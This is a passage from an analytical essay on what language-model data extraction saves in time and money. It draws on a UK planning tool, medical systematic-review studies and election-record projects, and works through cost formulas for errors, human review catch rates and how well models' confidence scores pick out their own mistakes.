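i.AI watched officers work with and without the tool. When the draft was good, they finished checking and correcting it in 5 to 20 minutes, a saving of 60–80%. i.AI had no data on how long a poor draft takes to fix, so it assumed that fixing one takes as long as starting from scratch. The overall saving is then roughly the share of good drafts times the saving on a good draft:

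0.65 × 0.75 ≈ 49%.

i.AI's own simulation gives 40–55%. A council with 600 documents would need about 260 hours instead of 515, or 26 minutes per document instead of 52. Extract's two minutes are a small part of the 26, and people account for the rest. If every draft were good, the saving would rise to about 75%, but it could go no higher unless officers also spent less time checking.

i.AI has low confidence in these time estimates, which come from a small number of users in test conditions. The range of 40–55% is also narrower than it should be. It comes from a simulation in which i.AI supposed that most records take around 40 minutes by hand and that a good draft most likely makes the job four times faster, and either supposition could be wrong. The assumption about poor drafts could err in both directions. Parts of a poor draft are usually worth keeping, which would make the true saving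 larger, but an officer also loses some time finding out that the draft is poor. Finally, all 413 documents were ones that somebody had already digitised. The rest may be harder.

The evaluation concludes that Extract is "not suitable to be an automated solution" and that user review is essential. Official announcements have suggested larger time savings than the evaluation does. In *Extract* (2025), a blog post from the week the prime minister launched the project, MHCLG wrote that a task taking a trained officer one to two hours could now take under three minutes and cost about 10p. A year later, in *Extract is here* (2026), MHCLG compared up to two hours by hand with two minutes for some types of document, a sixtyfold gain, whereas the evaluation estimates a twofold one. The 2026 post explains that officers review everything, but it compares the machine's draft with a person's finished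 record and uses the slowest manual case.

Accuracy also looked better in 2025, when 90% of boundaries passed the 80% overlap test on the small set of documents that the developers used while building the tool. On the larger and more representative set, only conservation areas came close to 90%. The developers wrote that year that they had solved the text quickly but that the maps were harder, and for those they chained Google's Gemini model to separate image-tracing tools. Extract's task is therefore harder than most office paperwork, and a model that only had to read text might well save more than half the time.

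The total saving is still modest. About 165,000 documents are not yet on the platform. If Extract saved 25 minutes on each, it would save about 70,000 hours, or a year's work for about 40 people. This estimate is probably too high, because some councils already have digital records that they have not put on the platform.

### Reviews of medical evidence

A systematic review gathers the studies on a medical question and combines their findings. Researchers copy the same facts from each paper into a table, such as how many patients took part, how old they were and what happened to them. This is extraction with a fixed schema. Normally two people do it separately and then resolve their differences, which takes a lot of time but produces a good reference for checking other extractions from the same papers.

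Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025) ran the most realistic test, reported in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*. They worked in six reviews already under way, covering 63 studies and 9,341 values. They compared the usual human-only process with one in which a version of Anthropic's Claude extracted the data and a person verified it. Judges who did not know which method had produced a value found errors in 9.0% of the assisted values and 11.0% of the human-only ones. Major errors were about equally common, at 2.5% and 2.7%. The assisted method saved a median of 41 minutes per study, although the researchers found it hard to track time consistently. They used models from Claude 2.1 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, so a current model might leave the human reviewer less to correct.

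Sercombe, Bryant and Wilson (2025), in *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction*, timed the model and the reviewer separately. Over 20 studies, a person working alone took an average of 36 minutes per study. Their version of ChatGPT took 26.6 seconds, and a person then spent 13 minutes reviewing its output. The model was about 80 times as fast as the person, but the whole process, including review, was only 2.7 times as fast.

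A randomised trial found a smaller effect. Ishikane, Kataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, asked four doctors and a pharmacist in Japan to fill in a form about each of several papers on mpox. They got a summary written by OpenAI's o3 model for some of the papers, chosen at random. The nine forms filled in with a summary took 27.5 minutes on average, and the eleven without took 34.5.

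The difference between those averages is 7.0 minutes, but the paper's discussion gives it as 7.9. That figure is an estimate adjusted for some people being faster and some papers harder than others, and the discussion quotes it beside the unadjusted averages as if they matched. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −1.5 to 17.3 minutes, so the result is not statistically significant. The data are consistent with anything from a slight slowdown to taking half the time.

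Two features of the trial probably limited the gain. The timed task had five steps, including assessing the paper and proposing a clinical action, and the model helped with only one. The researchers also gave the model only the first 10,000 characters of each paper, about half the average length of the papers in the trial. But some of the saving may come from translation, because the participants were native Japanese speakers reading English papers and the summaries were in Japanese. The control group could use translation software, but not other AI tools. A single expert checked whether the meaning of each answer was right and marked every answer in both groups correct.

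Cox, Osorio Mosquera and colleagues (2026) report much larger savings in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Systematic Literature Reviews in Metabolic Phenotyping*. They reviewed research on long COVID by hand, then had OpenAI's o3-mini repeat the main steps. The time fell from about 116 hours to about 10, and the cost from about $2,000, at the Australian minimum wage, to $15.35. Mean accuracy was 92%.

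Most of the 116 hours went on work other than extraction. The human reviewers spent 45 hours deciding which papers to include and 40 judging how reliable each one was. Extraction took them 32 hours and the model three and a half. The human figure also includes a second person's check, whereas the model's 10 hours leave out the time people need to check its answers. People have to check them because the model got about 8% of the facts wrong, or some 60 of 759 (23 from each of 33 papers). It was least accurate on the time between infection and taking part in the study, which it got right in only 58% of cases. Different papers describe that interval in very different words. Cox and colleagues want a person to verify every answer. If that took half of the original 32 hours, the saving in human time on extraction would be 50%. The $15.35 cost likewise covers the model but not the person checking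 its answers.

In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2*, Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each extract data from the same eight studies of repeat knee ligament surgery in young patients. The models took 27 and 36 minutes and cost $3.22 together. Both were fully correct on 315 of the 384 fields (82%). The paper's text says at least one model was fully correct on 365 fields (95%), but the categories in its results table add up to only 339 (88%). Many of the remaining answers were partly right, such as an average without its range. The researchers recommend the method as a first pass before human verification, but they timed neither the verification nor manual extraction, so the study does not show how much time the method would save.

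*ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction* has the same limitation. That paper reports 3.5 hours for the model and 25 to 30 hours for people, on 11 papers. Much of the enthusiasm about speed comes from comparisons of this kind. Converted to minutes per document, the studies look like this:

| Study | By hand | Model alone | Model and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Extract evaluation* | 52 | 2 | 26 (estimate) |
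| Sercombe and colleagues | 36 | 0.4 | 13.4 |
| Ishikane and colleagues | 34.5 | not reported | 27.5 |
| Cox and colleagues, extraction only | 58 | 6.4 | not measured |
| Vivekanantha and colleagues | not measured | 3.4 and 4.5 | not measured |

When the whole job was timed, it went 1.3 to 2.7 times as fast with a model. When only the model's part was timed, the gain looked ninefold or more. Faster models would hardly change the first result. Even if the ChatGPT tool had answered instantly, each study would still have taken 13 minutes, making the job at most 2.8 times as fast. Better models could speed up the whole job, but only if reviewers found less to correct or felt able to check less.

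One reason the medical figures are hard to apply to other offices is that the medical field fills in every record twice. Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues (2025), in *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, tested two tools that were right about 90% of the time. They proposed letting a tool replace the second extractor, who would instead settle disagreements between the tool and the first extractor. This could save a good deal of work in medicine, but an insurer that enters each claim once has no second extractor to replace.

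The other is the time spent on setup. Cox and colleagues wrote and tested 14 prompts for a review of 33 papers, and Sercombe and colleagues went through five versions of their instructions. Neither comparison includes this time. It could use up much of the saving on a single review, but it would hardly matter for an organisation that puts thousands of similar documents through one schema.

### Records that nobody would have made

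These studies all compare two ways of doing a job people already did. Cheaper extraction also leads people to make records they would otherwise have made much later or not at all.

The OpenElections project collects American election results by precinct, the small local area in which officials count votes. States and counties publish totals, but precinct results come in thousands of formats, many of them scans. A statewide file usually took months to produce. Derek Willis, who works on the project, reported finishing one faster before it used language models for this work. In January 2024 he posted a statewide file after less than a month of off-and-on work with Textract, an Amazon service that recognises text and tables in images (Willis, 2024). Narrower software could therefore already provide some of the gain that people now credit to language models.

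By 2025 Willis was using Gemini. Simon Willison (2025) describes the results from Cameron County, Texas, a scan of more than 600 pages with punched holes hiding some of the words. Willis had to split the scan into 100-page pieces and spent an hour on it, but the finished table matched the official vote totals. In six weeks the project converted results for more than half of the state's 254 counties. Willis wrote that this pace "simply wouldn't be possible with data entry or traditional OCR software".

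OpenElections would presumably have published some of these files eventually, since it was publishing results before it had such tools. Older results are a clearer case, because people had had many years to type them in and mostly hadn't. According to the University of Chicago Data Science Institute's *Data and Democracy*, decades of American election data existed only as scanned PDFs. The institute's team converted more than 3,000 pages with AI-based character recognition and gave the data to OpenElections, whose archive will now include federal results from 1920 to 1996.

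Time saved is the hours a job took before minus the hours it takes with a model, so it misses the gain from a job nobody did before. The hour spent on Cameron County would count as an extra hour of work.

Crediting the model with all the hours that typing would have taken also overstates the gain. Suppose a record costs *h* to make by hand and *m* with a model, and is worth *v* to whoever pays for it. If *v* is more than *h*, somebody was probably making the record already, and the model saves *h* − *m*. If *v* is between *m* and *h*, the record was not worth making before but is now, and the gain is *v* − *m*, which is positive but less than *h* − *m*. New records normally fall into this second case.

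Public records can be an exception, because most of their value goes to people who do not pay for them. MHCLG reports that Camden Council received 60% fewer planning-related calls after it published clearer planning data, which saved it over 21 hours a month, or about 250 hours a year. Extract would save an average council roughly the same amount of time, but only once, by digitising all of its 600 or so documents. Camden is a single example, and the ministry chose it to make its case. But if other councils had similar results, having the records would soon be worth more than the time saved in making them. Councils have left at least three quarters of these documents off the national platform, so without Extract, many of the documents may have no digital record at all.

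Extraction is also only one stage in producing usable data. The MIT Election Data and Science Lab compiles its own national set of precinct results, covering about 200,000 precincts in 2024. In *Inside the 2024 Precinct Project*, the lab's research director, Zayne Sember, writes that AI tools have considerably reduced the need to transcribe scans by hand. The dataset still took more than 500 days to produce after polls closed. Collecting the raw files is at most a fifth of the work, and most of the rest goes into making them consistent. Two reviewers also have to approve each state's data, using a program that runs around 200 checks.

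Sember also gave five models a poor 65-page scan from Wallowa County, Oregon, with one general prompt each. Claude Opus 4.7 covered all twelve precincts and every office, GPT 5.4 produced about 64% of the expected rows after an hour, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced no file. A project that relied on Sonnet 4.6 in this way would have saved nothing on this county, though one prompt per model is a limited test and newer models have come out since.

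### How much of business use is extraction

If extraction were already the most commercially valuable use of models, as Willison suspects, we would expect it to be common in usage data. For the June 2026 report of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) sorted Claude conversations by main output into more than 30 categories. Among work conversations in its chat product and in Cowork, a tool for longer tasks, the most common outputs were documents and reports (20%), explanations (9%), draft emails (7%), and analyses and summaries (6%). If extracted data had its own category, it accounted for at most 6%. Most of what people ask for at work in these products is new text. In its September 2025 report, Anthropic put coding at roughly a third of all use worldwide.

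These figures probably understate extraction. Anthropic counts only each conversation's main output, so one in which Claude pulls numbers from ten PDFs and then writes a report counts as a report. More importantly, a firm with thousands of documents would send them to the model through a programming interface (API), as the researchers did in the mpox, long COVID and orthopaedics studies, and chat logs would not include that work. The number of conversations also doesn't measure their value, since a firm might pay more for one overnight run through its contracts than for a thousand draft emails.

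Anthropic's January 2026 report combines how much of an occupation's work people bring to Claude with how often Claude succeeds at it, and finds that Claude is proficient in large parts of data entry keyers' work. This supports the view that models can do clerical extraction, but it does not show how many documents firms process this way.

The claim that extraction is already a large business use therefore still rests mainly on the impressions of people who build such systems. In the two fields where researchers have timed the savings, adoption was low at the last count. Ishikane and colleagues cite a study of 2,271 articles from 2017 to 2024 in which only about 5% reported using machine learning, mostly to choose papers rather than to extract data from them. Its data predate the current models, and use has probably grown since. Extract opened to every planning authority in England in June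 2026. By the middle of that month, 50 were using it, and it had processed just over 1,000 documents.

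## When an error costs more than the record is worth

Planning officers and medical researchers check a model's draft before they use it, and checking takes up most of the time the task still requires. A firm with a million invoices has an obvious reason to skip the checking, but average accuracy does not show whether skipping it would pay, because a few expensive errors can outweigh the savings from many correct extractions. This is the main objection to the economic case for extraction.

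Suppose 100 records cost $200 for a clerk to type by hand and $5 to extract with a model. The clerk gets one record wrong and the model gets five wrong, so the model saves $195 but makes four extra errors. If each error costs $10, the extra errors cost $40 and the firm still comes out $155 ahead. If each error costs $500, the same four errors cost $2,000, about ten times what the model saved.

### The cost of a record in three cases

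The same reasoning works for any costs and error rates. The figures below are invented, and the letters *h* and *v* had other meanings in the previous section.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| H | cost of making a record by hand | $2 |
| h | share of handmade records with an error | 1% |
| m | cost of making a record with a model | $0.05 |
| e | share of the model's records with an error | 5% |
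| v | cost of reviewing a record | $0.60 |
| d | catch rate, the share of errors that review finds | 90% or 50% |
| f | cost of fixing an error that review finds | $1 |
| L | error cost, the loss from a wrong record that somebody uses | $10 or $500 |

The expected cost of a record is then:

- by hand: H + h·L
- by model, unreviewed: m + e·L
- by model, reviewed: m + v + e·d·f + e(1−d)·L

When a reviewer checks the records, the firm pays for both the model and the reviewer on every record. The reviewer finds an error in a share e·d of records, and somebody fixes it. The reviewer misses an error in a share e(1−d), and the firm bears the full loss.

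| | L = $10 | L = $500 |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | $2.10 | $7.00 |
| By model, unreviewed | $0.55 | $25.05 |
| By model, reviewed, d = 90% | $0.75 | $3.20 |
| By model, reviewed, d = 50% | $0.93 | $13.18 |

Unreviewed use and the clerk cost the same when the cost of an error, L, is (H − m)/(e − h), or $48.75. A firm rarely knows its error cost exactly, but it may well know whether it is closer to $10 or $500, which is enough to choose between the two here. At $500, an unreviewed record costs $25.05 on average, so a firm that values the record at less than that would do better without it.

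At L = $500, the model with review beats the clerk only if the reviewer catches more than about 75% of the model's errors. The required rate rises towards 80% as errors get more expensive, because at 80% review cuts the model's error rate from 5% to 1%, the same as the clerk's. The next section covers what reviewers catch in practice.

The comparison is also a little unfair to the clerk, because nobody reviews the clerk's records. If a reviewer with the same 90% catch rate checked them too, each would cost $3.11 at L = $500, slightly less than the model's $3.20. When errors are this expensive, a firm would probably review every record anyway, and the model's cheap first draft matters much less.

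Using a single figure for L also hides the risk that the model makes more errors on the records where they cost most. Suppose an error costs $10 on nine records in ten and $500 on the tenth. If the model gets 5% of each group wrong, errors cost $2.95 per record on average. If it gets 4% of the first group and 14% of the second wrong, its overall error rate is still 5%, but errors cost $7.36 per record. This could easily happen, since a large contract tends to be longer and less standard than a small one.

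For a similar reason, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) leaves safety violations out of its overall score for AI agents. An agent that behaved well 99% of the time and caused a catastrophe 1% of the time would still have a good average. In the paper's customer-service test, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, although severe violations were rare among the best models.

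### How errors add up within a document

The error rates in the formulas apply to whole records, while many tests report accuracy per field. If a record has *n* fields, each correct with probability *a*, and errors are independent of one another, the error-free rate is *a* to the power *n*. For 50 fields:

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61%, and 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 95%.

The example's 5% error rate is demanding for a 50-field record because it requires 99.9% accuracy on each field. At 99% field accuracy, the model gets 39% of records wrong, and using its output without review costs $4.00 per record even when an error costs only $10. That is nearly twice the clerk's $2.10, though the clerk's figure assumes that only 1% of records are wrong, which would require 99.98% accuracy on each field of a record this long.

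Errors often cluster. Misreading one rule can make dozens of values wrong, as happened with the fund report and the broadcaster's totals. In Goh and Mueller's test on personal information, GPT-5 got 46% of the documents entirely right. At the same field accuracy, independent errors would have left about 30% entirely right.

How much clustering of errors helps depends on whether the loss comes from each bad record or each wrong field. At 99% accuracy, a 50-field record has an average of 0.5 wrong fields. If errors are independent, about 40% of records contain at least one, but if they come in groups of ten, only 5% do. Clustering therefore greatly reduces the loss when one wrong field spoils the whole record, for instance because an insurer's system rejects the claim. If each wrong field causes a separate loss, the average loss stays the same. Clustered errors are also easier to catch, since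 a reviewer who finds one wrong value has a reason to check the others.

Errors that cluster across documents are more of a problem. A model that misreads one supplier's layout will probably misread it on every invoice from that supplier. The average yearly loss may be no higher, but the losses come all at once, and a spot check of a few invoices could easily miss that supplier. The formulas use only averages, so they can't show whether a firm can survive a bad month.

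### Sending only the doubtful records to a person

A firm does not have to treat all records alike. In 1970 C. K. Chow published a rule for systems that are allowed to decline to answer. Applied to extraction, it compares the expected loss from accepting a record with the cost of handling it by hand. If *p* is the probability that a particular record is wrong, the firm should send it to a person when

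p·L > H + h·L.

The firm has already spent the few cents for the model, so they do not affect the decision. In the example, a clerk's record costs $2.10 in total at L = $10, so the firm should accept any record with less than a 21% chance of being wrong. At L = $500, a clerk's record costs $7.00, and the limit falls to 1.4%. The firm can also apply the rule to each field separately, so a 3% chance of error might be acceptable in a product description but not in a bank account number. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) likewise includes both the cost of human review and the human error rate in its method for choosing which cases to hand over.

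If the person reviews the model's record instead of starting again, the limit is lower still. Review saves money when p·d·(L − f) exceeds v. If the reviewer catches 90% of errors, the chance of error must be above 7.4% at L = $10, or about 0.13% at L = $500. When an error costs $500, the firm should therefore review nearly every record, unless it can identify records that are wrong less than about once in 750.

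All this requires knowing *p*. As *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026) points out, Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are accurate. The obvious source of *p* is the model, which can give a confidence score with each answer.

### Whether models know when they are wrong

Calibration and discrimination are separate qualities of a confidence score. A score is well calibrated if answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. It discriminates well if right answers get higher scores than wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A firm can correct poor calibration by checking a sample of records to see how often answers scored at 80% are right, but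 this does not fix poor discrimination, because the scores still do not separate the errors from the right answers.

Mathematics supplies an extreme example of the difference. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. On the 87 valid problems, its average stated chance was 62%, but it solved only nine (10%). Even among the nine it rated at 80% or higher, it solved three. Applying Chow's rule to these stated chances would have meant accepting far too much. The ratings were still useful for deciding which problems to try first, since the model solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more, compared with 5 of the other 70 (the AUROC was 0.714).

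Open conjectures are very different from routine work such as processing invoices, and calibration on ordinary questions has improved. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found noticeably better calibration in the recent ones. Discrimination had improved on customer-service tasks but not on general assistant tasks, where some of the newest models were worse. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models and scored their stated probabilities. The two best models did about as well as a human volunteer. Five did worse than a system that guesses at random and always states 25%, although several of those five were reasonably accurate.

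Models of similar accuracy can therefore differ considerably in how useful their confidence scores are. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked six flagship models 41 questions about synthetic financial documents, three times each. When given only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6-sol rated its confidence at 90 or more on every answer, with an average of 98.5, and was right 83% of the time. Claude Fable 5 averaged 94.5 on the answers it scored at 90 or more, and 94.8% of those were right. The automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong because of differences in date format or abbreviation, so GPT-5.6-sol was probably less overconfident than these figures suggest. But when nearly all scores are above 90, they provide little basis for separating answers that are likely to be right from those that are not.

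Two systems with similar accuracy can need different amounts of human review, which affects how many people a firm needs. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems on 750 audits of patient records, with a rule that sent some of the finished audits to a clinician. On its own, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To meet a reliability target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 of 29.6%. A buyer who looked only at accuracy would have seen almost no difference, and might have picked the system that needs about a third more review.

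On business documents, a model's own scores have been a poor guide to which of its answers are right. Researchers at the Singapore bank OCBC had two models extract fields from invoices and advertising orders (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Perception, Layout, and Validation*). If at most 10% of the values accepted without review could be wrong, a firm relying on the models' stated confidence could accept between 0.1% and 7.0% of the fields. Asking the same model five times and measuring how often its answers matched worked no better, because many of the errors were systematic and the model gave the same wrong value every time.

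The researchers then added checks from outside the model. These tested whether the printed text was legible and matched an OCR reading, whether the value appeared where that field usually appears on similar pages, whether totals added up, and whether a second model agreed. A small program trained on past records combined the results into one probability. With these checks, a firm could accept 49% to 72% of fields within the same 10% limit, or 28% to 68% within a 5% limit.

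These results look less bad for models in general given the two models tested. They got only 52% to 64% of values right under the test's matching rules, so even a perfect confidence score could not have cleared many more fields than the added checks did. One of them, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, had the worst-calibrated confidence of the 15 models in ConfidenceBench. A stronger model would probably clear more fields on its own. However, a 10% error limit is very loose for a bank. If each wrong field cost $500, errors would cost the bank an average of up to $50 per accepted field.

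*Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026) explains why models are poor judges of their own extractions. Many errors start with a blurred digit or a confusing layout on the page, and a model can assign full confidence to a misreading. Kumar, who works for a company that sells financial software, tested the older GPT-4o on invoices. The model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.692, and its token probabilities did about as well. OCR signals alone reached 0.896, and a combination of signals reached 0.928. The test covered only 267 fields, but its results are consistent with the bank's.

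Combined scores have to be trained on example documents, and they can be much less reliable on unfamiliar kinds. In *VERDICT*, Harikrishnan P M, Vignesh and colleagues (2026) trained a confidence layer for values extracted by Gemini 3 Flash. On the kinds of document used in training, the score for whether a value was correct had an AUROC of 0.940. On two unfamiliar kinds of form, it fell to 0.611 and 0.783. Labelling about 120 fields from the new forms largely repaired a related score, for whether the system had pointed to the right place on the page. That labelling is practical for a form a firm receives every day, but not for a contract it sees once. Chollet's argument also implies that errors will be most common in unusual documents, so the score may be least reliable on the documents with the most errors.

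A value is more likely to be right when two models agree on it, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they made errors independently. In Sánchez's test, models from six companies tended to fail on the same questions, though how strongly depended on the grading.

A model's confidence can also be misleading. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a narrow test of whether models could tell which answer a teenager had written, found that higher confidence went with more errors for three of six models. A firm that had a person check only those models' low-confidence answers would have been checking the wrong ones. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) found the opposite for a small model tested on 1,218 prompts. The 80% of answers with the highest confidence had an error rate of 2.6%, compared with 7.3% overall,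 so the remaining fifth held about 72% of the errors. Since results vary this much between models and tasks, a firm would have to test confidence scores on its own documents before relying on them.

### A simulation in which errors hardly matter

One economic model partly contradicts the objection. In *From Hype to ROI*, Casoria, Araldo and colleagues (October 2026) simulated the use of language models in a security operations centre, the team that investigates alerts about possible attacks on an organisation's computers. Most configurations lost money. The results depended mainly on how much of the work the language model could do without a person, provided it was accurate enough, and secondarily on the cost of correcting errors.

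The central formula is simple. The model gives a correct answer with probability E. A correct answer leaves the analyst with a fraction η of the original work, which includes writing the prompt and checking the output. After a wrong answer, the analyst redoes the whole task and has also wasted a fraction β. The share of work left is

E·η + (1 − E)(1 + β).

The researchers assume, based on studies of security work, that η is 0.75, so a correct answer saves a quarter of the time. They also set β at 0.75, which means analysts notice a wrong answer only after going through all of it. With these values, a model must be right more than 75% of the time to save any work. The most accurate of the six models in the simulation is right 92% of the time.

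That saving has to cover the one-off cost of adoption, such as training staff and changing procedures. The last column below shows the highest one-off cost at which the best models were still very likely to pay off, assuming the other inputs are fairly certain. The cost is spread over three years and given as a share of the original operating cost.

| Assumption | Work left at 92% accuracy | One-off cost the firm can bear |
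|---|---|---|
| Central case | 83% | about 10% |
| Wrong answers waste no extra time (β = 0) | 77% | 20% |
| Full autonomy (η = 0 and β = 0) | 8% | 80–90% |

The gap between the last two rows explains why autonomy ranks above errors. Wrong answers are a small share of the total, so reducing the loss from each one saves little, while every correct answer still takes three quarters of the time an analyst would need without the model. Even a model that was never wrong would save only 25% of the work unless people spent less time on its answers. The price of the model hardly mattered when the firm bought access through an API. Running a model on rented hardware usually lost money at 1,000 alerts a day, because the hardware cost more than the analysts' time it saved.

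However, the simulations leave out the errors that the objection is about, because they assume that analysts find and redo every wrong answer. The catch rate is then 100%, so the error cost L drops out and only the cost of fixing remains. With full autonomy, the simulations also assume that a correct answer takes no human time. These two assumptions do not fit together well, since somebody has to check the answers to find the wrong ones.

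Casoria and colleagues recognise this gap and deal with missed errors in a separate calculation. They take the cost of a missed attack to be $10.22 million, the average cost of a data breach in the United States. At that cost, one additional breach about every seven years would cancel the whole gain from full autonomy with the best model. The simulated centre handles about 208 real incidents a day, or some 530,000 in seven years. Even if the model answered only once per incident, at 92% accuracy it would give more than 40,000 wrong answers in that time. If just one of them led to a breach that analysts would have prevented, adoption would no longer pay.

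The two results are compatible. The time people spend matters more than the errors when somebody reliably catches them, but if errors can go unnoticed and do serious damage, the missed ones can determine whether the model is worth using at all. Rabanser and colleagues similarly argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when nobody checks its work.

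The finding that most configurations lose money also depends heavily on the setting. The estimated saving of about half for the planning tool Extract fits the same formula. Extract's drafts are good much less often than the best security model is right, yet the tool saves about three times as much work, because checking a good draft is much faster than making a record by hand. A wrong date in a tree preservation order can cause trouble, but it does not cost $10 million. The accuracy figures for security come mostly from multiple-choice tests, and many of the models tested are now obsolete.

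### Why partial automation can be the cheapest

If full autonomy brings the largest savings and the largest risks, a firm may do best by automating only part of the work. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* that partial automation is often the long-run outcome rather than a stage on the way to full automation. Getting an AI system to a good level of accuracy may be fairly cheap, but each further improvement takes more data and computing power than the last. At some point the next improvement costs more than the labour it would save, so a firm that minimises its costs stops and leaves the remaining work to people.

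The researchers applied their model to computer vision, where they had good data on the cost of accuracy. For individual firms, it was worth automating work that accounts for about 11% of the labour cost of tasks involving vision, and most of the saving came from partial automation. They expect the same logic to hold for language models but have not measured it.

Extraction costs rise in a similar way. In the ExtractBench Pro test, raising the error-free rate from 38% to 61% increased the cost from about 3 to 41 cents a page. For a short document, that is still much less than the cost of a clerk's time. The larger obstacle is that the remaining errors could be anywhere, so the firm has to pay people to look for them or accept the losses.

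Partial automation under Chow's rule gets around this if the confidence scores are good enough. Suppose an error in the invented example costs $50, close to the point where the clerk and the unreviewed model cost the same, and the fifth of records with the lowest confidence scores contains 72% of the errors, as in the test of the small model.

| At L = $50 | Cost per record |
|---|---|
| All by hand | $2.50 |
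| All by model, unreviewed | $2.55 |
| Least confident fifth redone by hand, the rest unreviewed | $1.25 |
| All reviewed, d = 90% | $0.95 |
| All reviewed, d = 50% | $1.93 |

Redoing the doubtful fifth by hand costs half as much as either extreme. If the scores were no better than chance at picking that fifth, the cost would stay at $2.55. Reviewing every record is cheaper still, but only if the reviewer is attentive. A firm that doubts its reviewers might therefore prefer to redo only the doubtful records from scratch, provided it has tested the scores on its own documents.

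In Li and colleagues' model, when many firms share a system, they can spread its development cost, which justifies making it more accurate and automating more of the work. Extraction already works largely this way, since one general-purpose model reads invoices for thousands of firms. The cost of deciding which records to trust is harder to share, because the documents, the error costs and the labelled examples differ between firms.

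## How errors are caught in single records and corrected in totals

Whether review saves money depends on the cost of checking a record and the share of errors the reviewer catches. In the earlier example with an error cost of $500, the model with review beat the clerk only if the reviewer caught about three quarters of the model's errors. When people use records only in bulk, for instance to work out what share of claims involve water damage, a statistician can often correct the total without finding any of the individual errors.

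### What makes a record cheap or expensive to check

A record is fastest to check when each value comes with a pointer to its source. Without one, the reviewer has to search the document, which is quick for a one-page letter but slow for a 137-page loan contract.

A pointer shows that a value is on the page, but not that it is the right value. In the synthetic fund report from ExtractBench Pro, the outdated figure of 181,170 appears on page 5. A reviewer who followed a pointer there would see a match and approve the error, unless they had read the note on page 2 about amendments.

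Checking a record against a total takes even less effort, because software can do it. Suppose the homeowner had also written that the damage came to £1,850. A record without the wardrobe would add up to only £1,500, so the program would detect that something was missing. Derek Willis compared the Cameron County table with the official vote totals in the same way. Such a check does not show which value is wrong, and it misses errors that cancel out. Many documents also have no totals to check against.

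Omissions are hard to find by reviewing a record, because it contains only what the model extracted. When GPT-6 Luna returned 91 of a patient's 1,277 test results, a reviewer could have confirmed all 91 and never learned about the other 1,186. Finding a missing row usually means reading the source document, which is the work the model was supposed to save. Plausible wrong values, such as 9 March instead of 3 March, are nearly as hard to catch, because a reviewer has to compare the record with the letter to notice them.

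### How many errors people catch

An experiment that predates language models suggests that checking records by eye is a weak form of review. In *Preventing human error* (2011), the psychologists Kimberly Barchard and Larry Pace randomly assigned 195 students to three ways of entering 30 data sheets. One group typed the data once, another typed it once and then compared it with the sheets by eye, and a third typed everything twice while software flagged mismatches. The students who checked by eye left about 30 times as many errors as those who typed everything twice, and did not do significantly better than those who never checked. Only 0.06% of the errors were blanks or impossible values, so automatic range checks would have missed nearly all of them.

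These students were checking their own typing. A person who reviews a model's output has a fresh eye, but also sees a suggestion that is usually right, and such suggestions can strongly influence judgment. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the images correctly. If a correct rating despite a wrong suggestion counts as catching an error, the least experienced radiologists caught about 20% of the errors and the most experienced about 45%.

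In a randomised trial in Pakistan (Qazi et al., 2025), 44 doctors who had all taken a course on using AI each diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. One group got sound advice and scored about 85%. The other group got advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases and scored about 73%. If the errors did no harm in the other three cases, they lowered the average score in the affected cases by more than 20 points.

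Reading a mammogram takes much more judgement than comparing a date with a line of text, so reviewers of simple fields probably do better than this. But people who check extracted data also often disagree about what counts as an error. In *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, three older models extracted data from medical studies, and two reviewers separately marked each value right or wrong. The reviewers agreed about 90% to 96% of the time on background facts, depending on the model, but only about 76% to 87% of the time on the studies' outcomes. When two reviewers disagree, at least one is mistaken, so at 76% agreement the reviewers misjudged at least 12% of the values on average.

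The best evidence that review of extracted data can work is the test by Gartlehner and colleagues, in which the model with a human verifier did slightly better than people alone, but 9.0% of the verified values were still wrong. This is the error rate after review, not the share of errors that reviewers caught, but it suggests that a firm should test a 90% catch rate before using it in the cost formula. A simple test is to plant known errors in a batch of records and count how many the reviewers find.

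As a model improves, it makes fewer errors, but reviewers probably catch an even smaller share of them because they come to rely on the model. A reviewer who finds an error in one record out of 500 has less reason to keep looking than one who finds an error in every fifth record.

### Using a second model as the reviewer

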